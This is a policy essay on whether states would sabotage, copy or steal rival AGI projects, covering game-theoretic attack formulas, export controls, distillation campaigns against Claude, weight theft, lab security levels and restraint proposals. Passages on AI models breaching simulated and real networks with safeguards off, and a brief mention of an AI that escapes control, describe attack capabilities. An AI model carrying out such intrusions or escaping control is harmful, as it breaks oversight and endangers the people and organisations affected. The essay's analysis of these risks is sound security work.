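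Root (2026), another RAND author, comes closer to expecting sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a game and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium when the two sides play only once, meaning that each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does. Root then adds risks that build up and threaten everyone, such as misuse or AI that doesn't do what its makers intended, and these could give rivals a reason to cooperate. A one-shot game suits a race that ends in a single decisive breakthrough. But the United States and China have dealt with each other for decades and expect to go on doing so, which gives both more reason for restraint than they would have in a one-shot game.

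### Why the leader might be the likelier attacker

A declining state has a motive for preventive war. A state with a monopoly on AGI has this motive just before its rival catches up, because it will never again be as strong relative to that rival. The finding about monopolies is surprising because the state without AGI seems to be the one in decline.

Judging by the four variables, this might be the more dangerous moment. A state that already has AGI no longer has to guess whether the technology works or what it can do for an army. It may have better cyberweapons than its rival, and perhaps better defences against retaliation. If the leader is the United States, its rival has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so there is less to hit. Clark concludes that a state is more likely to attack if it is in the lead and believes that the technology is immensely powerful.

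The leader might put *s* at 0.9 and *e* at 0.6 in the formula, and its new advantages might halve the risk of nuclear war, which would lower *C* to 10. With *h* still at 0.5, the attack is worthwhile if *L* is above about 37, compared with 200 for the laggard in the earlier example.

*L* may well be smaller for the leader, though, because a rival that catches up may only restore the rough equality the two countries have lived with before, whereas a laggard fears domination. The leader has good reason to attack only if it thinks equality would be intolerable, perhaps because it expects the rival to overtake it or use AGI recklessly.

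The leader's temptation to attack its rivals also depends on the length of its lead. The leader can ignore them if AGI lets it improve too quickly for anyone to catch up, and it hardly has time to plan an attack if a rival is only weeks behind. The temptation is strongest between these extremes, when the leader has time to attack but a rival could still catch up.

The closest precedent also weighs against this argument. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. This shows that having a monopoly and knowing it will end isn't enough to make a state attack. But the US arsenal was small and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe, so a state with a more useful monopoly might not show the same restraint.

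Even if Burdette and Demelash are right that a war to preserve a monopoly is more likely than a war to prevent one, both are unlikely. The first could be several times as likely as the second and still be improbable.

### What a losing state could do instead

A state that sees its rival about to win has options between attacking and doing nothing. Mueller, whose RAND commentary with Rehman and Mazarr criticised the idea of mutual sabotage, has drawn up a typology of possible responses. According to the abstract reproduced in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, the typology concentrates on preventive actions meant to undermine an opponent's AI development. Mueller asks how leaders would respond if a rival were on the verge of AGI, and if their own state got there first and then faced challengers. Burdette and Demelash compare the same two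 positions.

Some alternatives to an attack are peaceful. A losing state can spend more on its own programme, offer a deal, or accept second place and concentrate on using AI well. It can also copy the leader's work. Each of these options makes an attack less attractive, because a government should compare attacking with its next best option rather than with doing nothing.

Suppose a laggard is almost convinced of the danger and puts both *s* and *h* at 0.9. With *L* at 100, the expected harm is 81. An attack that removes 40% of this saves about 32, well above its cost of 20. Now suppose that copying the leader's models would also remove 40% of the expected harm, at a cost of only 2. The state should copy first. That would leave an expected harm of about 49, and an attack would then save just over 19, slightly less than it costs. A state might therefore have a better option than attacking,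 even when an attack on its own would be worth the cost.

Mueller draws on the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation to identify what might push leaders towards attack. He thinks uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to act especially strong, since leaders can't rule out the worst. But it could also discourage them from taking a great risk when they don't know how large or close the danger is.

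Kreps is more pessimistic about uncertainty. Her chapter in the 2025 collection argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, in which states misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. This is hard to reconcile with the RAND framework, in which a rapid shift is one of the things that make an attack tempting. Openness might remove false alarms, but if the alarm is justified, a faster race gives both sides less time to find an alternative to conflict.

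### Export controls as prevention without force

A leader that worries about losing its monopoly can restrict what it sells, which is less risky than attacking. The United States can withhold advanced chips from China without damaging anything in China. In the framework, export controls are a preventive option with modest effectiveness and a very low risk of war. The leader loses sales, but unlike with a bombing raid, it can tighten or relax the controls as it learns how well they work.

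Chinese laboratories legally avoided earlier controls by using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. American exporters now need licences for advanced AI chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

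According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. A licence requirement need not cut off all access, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Still, few acts of sabotage could be expected to lastingly halve a leading laboratory's pace at so little risk to the saboteur.

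Export controls work slowly, however, because they limit the chips a rival can obtain in future but leave its existing clusters running. If Chinese developers were weeks away from AGI, a ban on new chips would come too late, and an American government determined to keep its monopoly would have only more violent options left. Export controls work best as a substitute for an attack when the leading state imposes them long before anyone would seriously consider attacking.

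It is harder to judge whether export controls also make the other side more likely to attack, but the experience so far is fairly reassuring. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the best-documented responses have been smuggling chips, renting them abroad and making more at home. None of these involves force, but they were all available when the controls were looser, and the new rule is meant to close off one of them.

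The worrying precedent is Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 after the United States cut off its oil that summer. Japan had limited reserves and no adequate substitute, so the embargo gave its leaders a deadline. It was not the only cause, because they were already at war in China and wanted to seize the oil of South-East Asia. China does not face a similar deadline when it cannot buy chips, because chips keep working for years, whereas oil is used up, and China has a growing chip industry of its own. A total cutoff just as leaders in Beijing came to believe that AGI was near would resemble 1941 much more closely.

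Taiwan makes the problem worse. Its disputed status already raises fears of a war between the United States and China, as Rendall and colleagues note. As long as China can buy the advanced chips made there, or rent time on them, it loses something if the factories stop. If it can do neither, damage to the factories hurts its rivals far more than it hurts China. Controls on this access don't make a war to obtain AGI any easier to win, but they weaken one of China's reasons for leaving the leader's supply chain alone.

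### If leaders believe the strongest claims

The usual reply to the RAND paper is that its low estimate depends on what leaders believe, and beliefs can change quickly. The paper's framework allows for this. In the first example, the attack was worth 10 and cost 20. If the government's estimates of *s* and *h* rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the attack is worth about 32. Burdette and Demelash accept that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they expected AGI to leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction. Those leaders would also have to think that force could prevent this without starting a general war.

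Such leaders could be wrong about the technology and still attack. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller stresses that even if AGI could never make a disarming nuclear strike possible, fear that a rival was about to gain that ability might lead to preventive action. In the same volume, Brundage warns that a state in this position might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first". Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons is therefore reassuring only if leaders accept it.

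*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND crisis exercises in which participants recommended an American response to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. Participants don't face the consequences of their recommendations, so the exercises are a poor guide to how willing a real government would be to start a war. The finding about procedures is more troubling, because those procedures are where someone is most likely to challenge a mistaken belief.

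Rendall and colleagues think leaders might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if a rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. Two of the three, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that states in a race to AGI would consider both sabotage and physical attack.

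A state that considers an attack may never launch one, and the Cuban missile crisis supports both sides of this argument. President Kennedy risked nuclear war to reverse a shift in power, but he chose a naval blockade and a bargain over an air strike, even though he had photographs of the missiles. A government that followed his example would probably start with the mildest measure that might work, and would want very good evidence before going further.

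It is unclear how close today's leaders are to believing the strongest claims. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but a politician can say this about any important industry without expecting the loser to be conquered. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence at all. This doubt is a major reason the probability of war is low, and continued progress in AI could weaken that doubt.

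Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Officials who understand how powerful AI may become are better prepared for it, but they may also be more willing to attack. He thinks the natural answer is to tell them anyway, but admits that this doesn't fully resolve the worry.

A low annual probability also adds up over time. If the chance of a preventive war were 1% a year, it would be nearly 10% over a decade. One such war between nuclear powers could kill more people than any war in history. The RAND researchers still take the risk seriously. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race.

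## The view that rivals will copy AI instead of attacking it

Governments may prefer copying a rival's AI to attacking it. A state that is behind can use the leader's research instead of doing its own. On this view, it will go on imitating and stealing for as long as that keeps it close, and it won't want to destroy the data centres that produce what it copies.

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower". It would let American companies do the pioneering work and even reach AGI first, expecting to put the technology to better use itself. Its leaders might also doubt that the US government could control AGI built by a private laboratory. Such a state would prioritize espionage and see sabotage as counterproductive, because sabotage would cut off the research it depends on. Mueller says only that Chinese leaders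 might think this way.

### What sabotage would cost a follower

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the leader's AI is at level 10 and improves by one level a month. The follower copies everything six months late, so it is at level 4. Its own research alone could add half a level a month. After a year without an attack, the leader is at 22 and the follower at 16.

If sabotage instead stops the leader for the first six months, the follower reaches 10 by copying the leader's earlier work. It then has nothing newer to copy for the rest of the year, and its own research takes it to 13. The leader resumes work and ends the year at 16. Sabotage narrows the gap from six levels to three, but the follower ends the year three levels lower than it would have without sabotage.

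The case for copying is strongest when a state wants good AI more than it wants to hold its rival back. A government that wants AI for its factories and army, for example, would rather copy a rival's AI than attack it. If the government's main fear is the gap between itself and its rival, it might prefer to attack, provided it could avoid retaliation.

### Copying a model through its outputs

A competitor can distill a stronger model without breaking in, just by sending it a huge number of questions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the American think tank CNAS, explains that the stronger model can write new training examples, reveal its step-by-step reasoning, clean up existing data or grade another model's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) points out that Google makes its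 smaller Gemini Flash models this way. The dispute is over competitors who distill a company's models without permission.

The most detailed account of a distillation campaign by competitors is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Three Chinese companies held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is how a fast follower should behave, and a company that works this way would lose a source of training data if Anthropic's clusters went offline.

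CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). DeepSeek's R1 model needed only about 6.4 billion tokens for its fine-tuning on worked examples. A third of the total would be about 8 to 20 times as much, not orders of magnitude more, as CNAS says. DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it collected about 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set. MiniMax collected far more. These figures cover only what one American company detected on its own service.

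In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, also accused entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). He conceded that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, as Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported.

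In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) went further, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of companies and dating the activity back to late 2024. The agencies said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the activity, but that wouldn't show that it directed the companies, which have an obvious commercial motive of their own.

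Some of the advisory's details cannot be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1's release in January. Anthropic's own records support the general accusation, but the error is a reason not to rely on the advisory for specifics.

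China denies all of it. In April its embassy in Washington called the claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September the Commerce Ministry called them baseless, according to a summary in National Law Review, *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). But the ministry spent much of its reply defending distillation as a neutral and common technique that American developers had used on Chinese models. Anthropic's evidence concerns whether these companies used fraudulent accounts, which is a separate question from whether distillation is a normal practice.

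How much the copying helps is less clear. The American agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and warns against assuming that their progress rests solely on theft. Nobody outside the companies can measure the effect, because, as CNAS explains, that would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The scale of the campaigns is good evidence that the companies find distillation worthwhile, but it doesn't show that they would be far behind without it, so Toner's reading is safer.

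Even when distillation works, it can only speed up parts of another model's training, not reproduce a whole model, so the copier still needs capable researchers and a good model to start from. It also needs chips. Using answers produced on American machines saves the copier some computing, but training on them still takes compute. The copier also depends on its rival for those answers. The agencies advise American companies to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers, so the copier could end up training its next model on deliberately degraded material.

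### Stealing secrets

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by one engineer, Linwei Ding, who joined Google in 2019 and began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. At his trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Ding meanwhile founded a company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes one of the company's documents on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

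In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge wrote that there was no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Ding did apply to a Chinese government talent programme in late 2023, but months after the period the charges covered. The case is good evidence that one employee can steal the plans of an AI supercomputer, but weak evidence of theft by a state.

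It is also unclear what anyone gained from the files. Toner notes that stolen chip designs are of little use without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. She says an algorithmic secret about how to train models, by contrast, needs no factory and may fit into a sentence or two that a thief can find in a company's internal messages. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information of this kind. *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual. Such secrets lose value as methods change, and the thief still has to train the model.

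Getting caught copying AI has had mild consequences so far. The judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, and in October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The distillation campaigns have led to a memo, an advisory and a bill that a committee of the House of Representatives approved unanimously. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) said that the April memo might complicate President Trump's visit to Beijing. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported that by September the two governments were planning another meeting between their leaders. Diplomacy seems unlikely to continue like this after a missile strike on a data centre.

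### Stealing weights

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. The closest public case is a leak in March 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online for anyone to download, about a week after Meta began sharing the model with approved researchers. Toner's examples of theft from the AI industry include secrets, hardware designs and training data, but not weights.

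The absence of known thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. If a state used a stolen model only inside its own intelligence agencies, the owner would have little chance to recognise it. A company that discovered such a theft might also have good reasons to keep quiet. The absence of known cases is better evidence that no Chinese company has sold a stolen American model as its own, because customers and competitors would examine the model closely.

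A state that is behind in AI should want the leader's model weights most. With them, it can skip months of training, remove the model's safeguards and train the model further. It still can't make the next model, because the weights file contains neither the training data nor a record of how the developers used that data.

A rival that copies a model does not also get the chips to run it. The memory needed just to hold a model gives a rough idea of how many copies a state could run. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 fills the memory of 35 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Any government can obtain that many. If every H100-equivalent came with that much memory, Huawei's site at Horinger could hold about 2,300 copies and Colossus 2 about 42,000. A few thousand copies would be plenty for hacking or weapons design. But having so many fewer than the other side would be a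 serious handicap in a contest to automate research, where the side that can run more copies can try more ideas.

### How well laboratories guard the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, provides the usual scale for rating defences. It sorts them into five security levels according to the strongest attacker they would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Budget for one operation |
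|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

A great power that badly wanted a model would attack at level 5. Nevo and colleagues thought that companies could not reach level 5 security without help from national security agencies. No leading laboratory has publicly shown that it meets level 4 or 5. Anthropic tightened its protection of weights in May 2025 to stop criminals and most insiders, but did not claim that it could stop a state that singled it out.

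*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem has since grown. Drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts, it finds that security is falling further behind the adoption of AI, and that laboratories face state threats that no company can handle alone. One of its priorities is tamper-proof hardware for storing weights, which still has to be designed and built. Some of its authors work for a company that sells security assessments to AI laboratories, which the paper discloses as a conflict of interest, but their view of the threat from states is consistent with RAND's earlier one.

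AI is making theft easier. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost for the newer of the two models was $168, and at that price a level 4 attacker's budget would pay for nearly 60,000 attempts.

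The test was easier than a real theft in some ways. The network had no active defenders, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. A real thief would also have to get several terabytes of weights out of a company unnoticed. But RAND assumes in its scale that a state can attack at level 4 because it employs many skilled people, and that labour has become cheap. Companies can use the same models to find their own weak points first, though a state needs to succeed only once. Which side benefits more will depend on how fast companies repair what they find.

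An intruder could also take valuable secrets without reaching the weights, if Toner is right that such secrets sit in messages between colleagues. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, October 2026) describes an intrusion that year. Researchers at the security company Cathedral said their AI agents got into the systems in under 12 hours, through another company's software, and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' details but no weights or source code, and said Cathedral exaggerated the risk.

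### If the leader withheld its best models

Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use. Toner says laboratories already rely on their own models, some of them unreleased, to automate their work. If the leader kept its best systems to itself, a follower could still distill older ones, but it would learn less and less about the frontier.

In the example above, suppose the leader stops releasing models at the start of the year. The follower catches up with the old releases, reaches 10 after six months, and finishes the year at 13. The leader finishes at 22. Sabotage would now bring the leader down to 16 and leave the follower at 13. Because the leader is withholding its models, sabotage no longer slows the follower's own progress, and only the fear of retaliation is left to restrain the follower.

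A follower in this position would probably try theft first. Insiders and hackers can reach models that customers never see, and theft is much less provocative than an explosion. But if the leader also secured its staff and its weights, the follower would have nothing left to copy. Katzke and Futerman's warning that good security gives rivals more reason to use force applies most strongly to a leader that closes every route to copying.

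Complete secrecy is expensive for the leader, however, because customers pay for much of its computing. A company would give up that income only if it thought its models were worth more developing their own successors than serving customers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage this intelligence recursion, so copying would become least useful around the time the motive to attack was strongest.

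### If a short lead were decisive

Copying always involves some delay. MiniMax needed only a day to start questioning a new model, but a company still has to train on the answers and test the result. A six-month delay hardly matters in a long competition, but it matters a great deal if the leader can use that time to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Suppose that level 20 gives such an advantage. In the original example, the leader reaches it after ten months, when the follower is at level 14. If sabotage stops the leader for six months, the leader reaches it after sixteen months, when the follower is at level 15. A single attack therefore delays the leader by six months but only narrows the gap at that point from six levels to five. The follower would have to attack again or use the delay to negotiate.

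Unlike other ways of copying, stealing the weights involves no delay. A state that stole the level 20 model would have it on the same day as its maker, though with far fewer chips to run it on. The more a short lead matters, the less distillation is worth and the more a state should be willing to spend on stealing the weights. A fast follower has reason to be patient only while it expects the race to continue, and Mueller accepts that an attack might be especially likely if a rival seemed about to win the race and keep the technology to itself.

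A state could also copy AI and attack it. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood 2026) argues that China already combines distillation and direct theft with efforts to sabotage American development. The cases described here document copying, and none involves sabotage. Still, the combination makes sense in theory, since a state loses least by wrecking a cluster when it has just stolen the model trained there. If the follower in the example steals the leader's weights on the first day, it starts the year at 10 and its own research takes it to 16. If it also stops the leader's progress for six months, the leader finishes at 16 as well.

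## The view that restraint and resilience can remove the motive

A rival's choice between copying AI and attacking it depends partly on what the leading state does first. Several researchers think the leader could remove much of the motive for an attack without threatening to sabotage anyone else's AI. They want it to build projects that can survive an attack, and to convince its rivals that they have less to fear from its success. Some ways of protecting the projects make it harder to reassure rivals.

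### Three ways to discourage an attack

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the options into three approaches. A state can *protect and preempt*, which mostly means making an attack unlikely to succeed, for example by intercepting missiles, hiding or hardening its sites, or keeping spare capacity. This approach also includes striking the rival's weapons first, which advocates of restraint would leave out. A state can *threaten and respond*, so that the rival would lose more than it gained by attacking. Or it can *reassure and reward*, to make peace more attractive to the rival, for example by sharing technology.

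Each approach changes a different term in the earlier formula, in which an attack is worthwhile when *s* × *h* × *e* × *L* exceeds *C*. Protection lowers *e*, the share of the danger that an attack would remove. Threats raise *C*, the attacker's expected losses. Reassurance lowers *h*, the chance that the stronger state would exploit its position. The other two terms are *s*, the chance that power shifts at all, and *L*, the harm from being dominated.

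Protection is expensive, and the attacker can look for whatever the defender has left exposed. Protection also works badly against attacks that take almost no resources to attempt, such as some cyberattacks, because even a tiny chance of success makes them worth trying.

A state can punish an attacker only if it knows who the attacker is. Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven games on the platform that Predd and colleagues had described. In the games, China stirred up American anger about AI and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The players struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond in time for it to matter. Each game lasted only two hours, so the games show where confusion is likely, but not how long a government would take to make these decisions.

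Reassurance is slow. Mueller warns that a suspicious rival will notice whatever fits its suspicions and discount the rest. Rewards work best if they continue only while the rival behaves well, because a state that has already collected its reward has less reason to do so.

### Where the approaches conflict

Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay exposed, so that rivals feel safe because they can credibly threaten to destroy the sites. A state following Mueller's first approach would harden its data centres, which would undermine that threat.

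Suppose that *L* is 100, *C* is 20, *s* is 0.9, *h* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.4. An attack would save the rival 18, slightly less than *C*. If the leader hardens its sites and lowers *e* to 0.3, an attack would save only 13.5, provided nothing else changes. But if the rival takes the hardening as proof that the leader means to dominate it, and raises *h* to 0.9, an attack would save about 24. That is more than *C*, so the hardening would have made an attack worthwhile.

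Mueller is not very worried that protecting AI sites will alarm rivals, because most protective measures do little to help a state attack anyone. A rival therefore has good reason not to fear a spare electrical transformer as it would a new missile. This is less reassuring if the rival fears the AI itself, since anything that protects the site also protects the AI.

The other approaches also conflict with each other. Openness may calm a rival, but it also reveals where to attack. The forces needed to threaten retaliation look much like preparations for a first strike. Placing AI sites near civilians could make the threat more believable, because an attack would be more likely to start a larger war, but Hendrycks and colleagues want the sites far from cities to make such a war less likely. Mueller notes that deliberately leaving American AI exposed would be difficult anyway, because it is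 so large and spread out and private companies own most of it.

Some measures avoid these conflicts. Better attribution helps a state punish an attacker without alarming anyone who wasn't planning an attack. Spare capacity is also fairly harmless, though companies may resist paying for it. Mueller wants teams of experts to act as attackers and look for weaknesses the owners have missed. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, but admits that the US government has little influence over such claims compared with companies trying to attract investors.

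### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr proposes a fuller alternative to MAIM, called Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. They could also cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others.

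Because promises alone would not be enough, the United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. The most important element is resilience, which *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. For Mazarr, this includes dispersed and defended data centres, much stronger cybersecurity, and practice at running essential services when systems fail. He also wants any attacker to expect retaliation, as in the Cold War.

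The proposal rests on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. Laboratories would still have to test even a brilliant AI's discoveries, and factories would still have to make its products. If he is right, there will be no obvious moment at which a rival must attack or submit. The more urgent dangers would be separate incidents, such as a terrorist's engineered pathogen or an AI that escapes control, and neither country could prevent most of these by bombing the other's data centres.

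Mazarr accepts that leaders might think differently if a single great threshold appeared. His plan also conflicts with itself, because it includes both transparency and hiding parts of the AI infrastructure. A rival that discovered a hidden site would have good reason to doubt everything else it had been told. Dispersing sites openly would give much of the same protection without that risk.

His call for continued investment is less a call to race than it first appears, because if both countries keep up, neither faces the large, sudden loss of power that makes the commitment problem so dangerous.

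### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race to AGI, but they do not propose to slow the race either. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy has two main sets of measures. The first makes the American AI industry harder to disrupt. Examples in Mueller's earlier chapter include duplicate facilities (some in allied countries), the capacity to rebuild, and the removal of single points of failure. The second develops defences against the AI-enabled weapons a rival might acquire. In the formula, these defences lower *L* for the United States, because a country that can defend itself against the winner's new weapons has less to fear from coming second.

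The term "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, where a force that could "ride out" an attack did not have to respond at once. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller contrasts the 1950s, when each superpower feared a disarming surprise attack, with the late 1960s, when both had arsenals that could survive one. Crises became less intense because leaders no longer had to act immediately. Mueller and Frelinger compare the AI race to shooting rapids, where much of the task is to survive and the crew has limited control over the boat's speed.

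The comparison with nuclear weapons is incomplete. Survivable arsenals made the Cold War more stable because both sides had them and they guaranteed retaliation. An American AI industry that could survive any attack would make attacking it less useful and give Washington less reason to strike first, but it would not make China less afraid of what the surviving AI might do. If anything, China would have more to fear, because it could no longer stop the project.

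### How a state might prove its restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not use AI to threaten another country's survival (which they call "trampling"), even if it could do so easily. They think reassuring China would also serve American interests, because a war with a near-equal would be terrible for the United States even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

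Patell and Guest ask for promises from the government, even though private companies build the AI. They argue that the government can buy what the companies make, and that rivals may see little difference between them. They cite research finding that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's AI as an extension of American state power.

Restraint faces two obstacles. The first, called the *power shift* problem, is a severe form of the commitment problem, since a penalty that would hurt today might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. The second, the *type shift* problem, is that intentions change. A government that sincerely means to hold back may lose an election, or its leaders may find domination more tempting once it is within reach.

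Their model gives a threshold for the second problem. If the rival expects to lose *c* from a war and *V* from being trampled, it attacks when it puts the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive above *c*/*V*. With a war loss of 20 and a trampling loss of 100, the threshold is 20%. American voters choose a president every four years, so a rival could easily put the chance above 20%. The threshold matters only if the penalty is too small to hold back an aggressive government, because a large enough penalty would also hold back a newly aggressive one.

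A state can make a promise believable by sending a costly signal, an action that an insincere state would be unwilling to take or that would leave the state worse off if it broke the promise. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Would it stop a state that secretly plans to dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that voters and allies could enforce | Only if the penalty exceeds the gain from domination |
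| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Paying for research on making AI follow published rules | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Funding that research for years | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for keeping the promise | Assets held by a third party | Only if the assets are worth more than the gain from domination |

Sunk costs can work as signals in ordinary diplomacy. A state that mobilises its army shows that it cares about a dispute, because a state that cared less wouldn't bother. But sunk costs don't show that a state's restraint is sincere. A state that secretly plans to dominate has even more to gain from avoiding an attack than a sincere one, so it will make the same sacrifice and wait.

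### Compute held in escrow

A reducible cost could be an escrow, in which a third party holds assets and returns them only if the owner keeps its promise. Money is awkward to use because the United States could keep its promise until it got the money back and then break it. Patell and Guest think AI chips are more promising. The United States would house a large number of them in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The chips could stay there permanently, so the host could seize or destroy them if the United States ever broke its promise.

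An example with invented numbers shows when the escrow would help. Suppose the chips are worth 10 to the United States. The rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the United States does not want to dominate it, a 30% chance that the United States would gain 8 by dominating it, and a 60% chance that the gain would be 50. Without the escrow, *h* is 0.9. With it, the United States would hold back if it stood to gain only 8, because it would lose chips worth 10, so *h* falls to 0.6.

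Let *L* be 100, *e* 0.4 and *C* 20, as before. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, *s* is 1. An attack would then save the rival 36 without the escrow and 24 with it. Both are more than 20, so it would attack either way. To prevent this, the United States would have to place chips worth more than 50 in escrow.

If the rival instead puts *s* at 0.7, an attack saves about 25 without the escrow and about 17 with it. The same chips now prevent the attack. The rival still sees a 42% chance of being dominated, but it no longer thinks an attack is worthwhile. Patell and Guest are therefore more hopeful about restraint when rivals are unsure, because a promise that isn't fully convincing can still change a close decision.

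The escrow faces serious practical difficulties. An aggressive United States might take its chips back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival simultaneously, before the host could destroy the chips. The United States would have to trust the host with the chips, and China would have to trust it to destroy them if necessary. The host could also gain access to the weights of any model run there. As AI made chips more plentiful, the escrow would have to grow to remain effective. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to anything like this today.

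### Guarantees built into the technology

A *foreclosure guarantee* would make domination impossible or nearly impossible, rather than expensive. Developers might build AI that lacked the most threatening abilities, or that had them but refused to use them against other countries. More modestly, developers could include respect for sovereignty in the published rules for a model's behavior.

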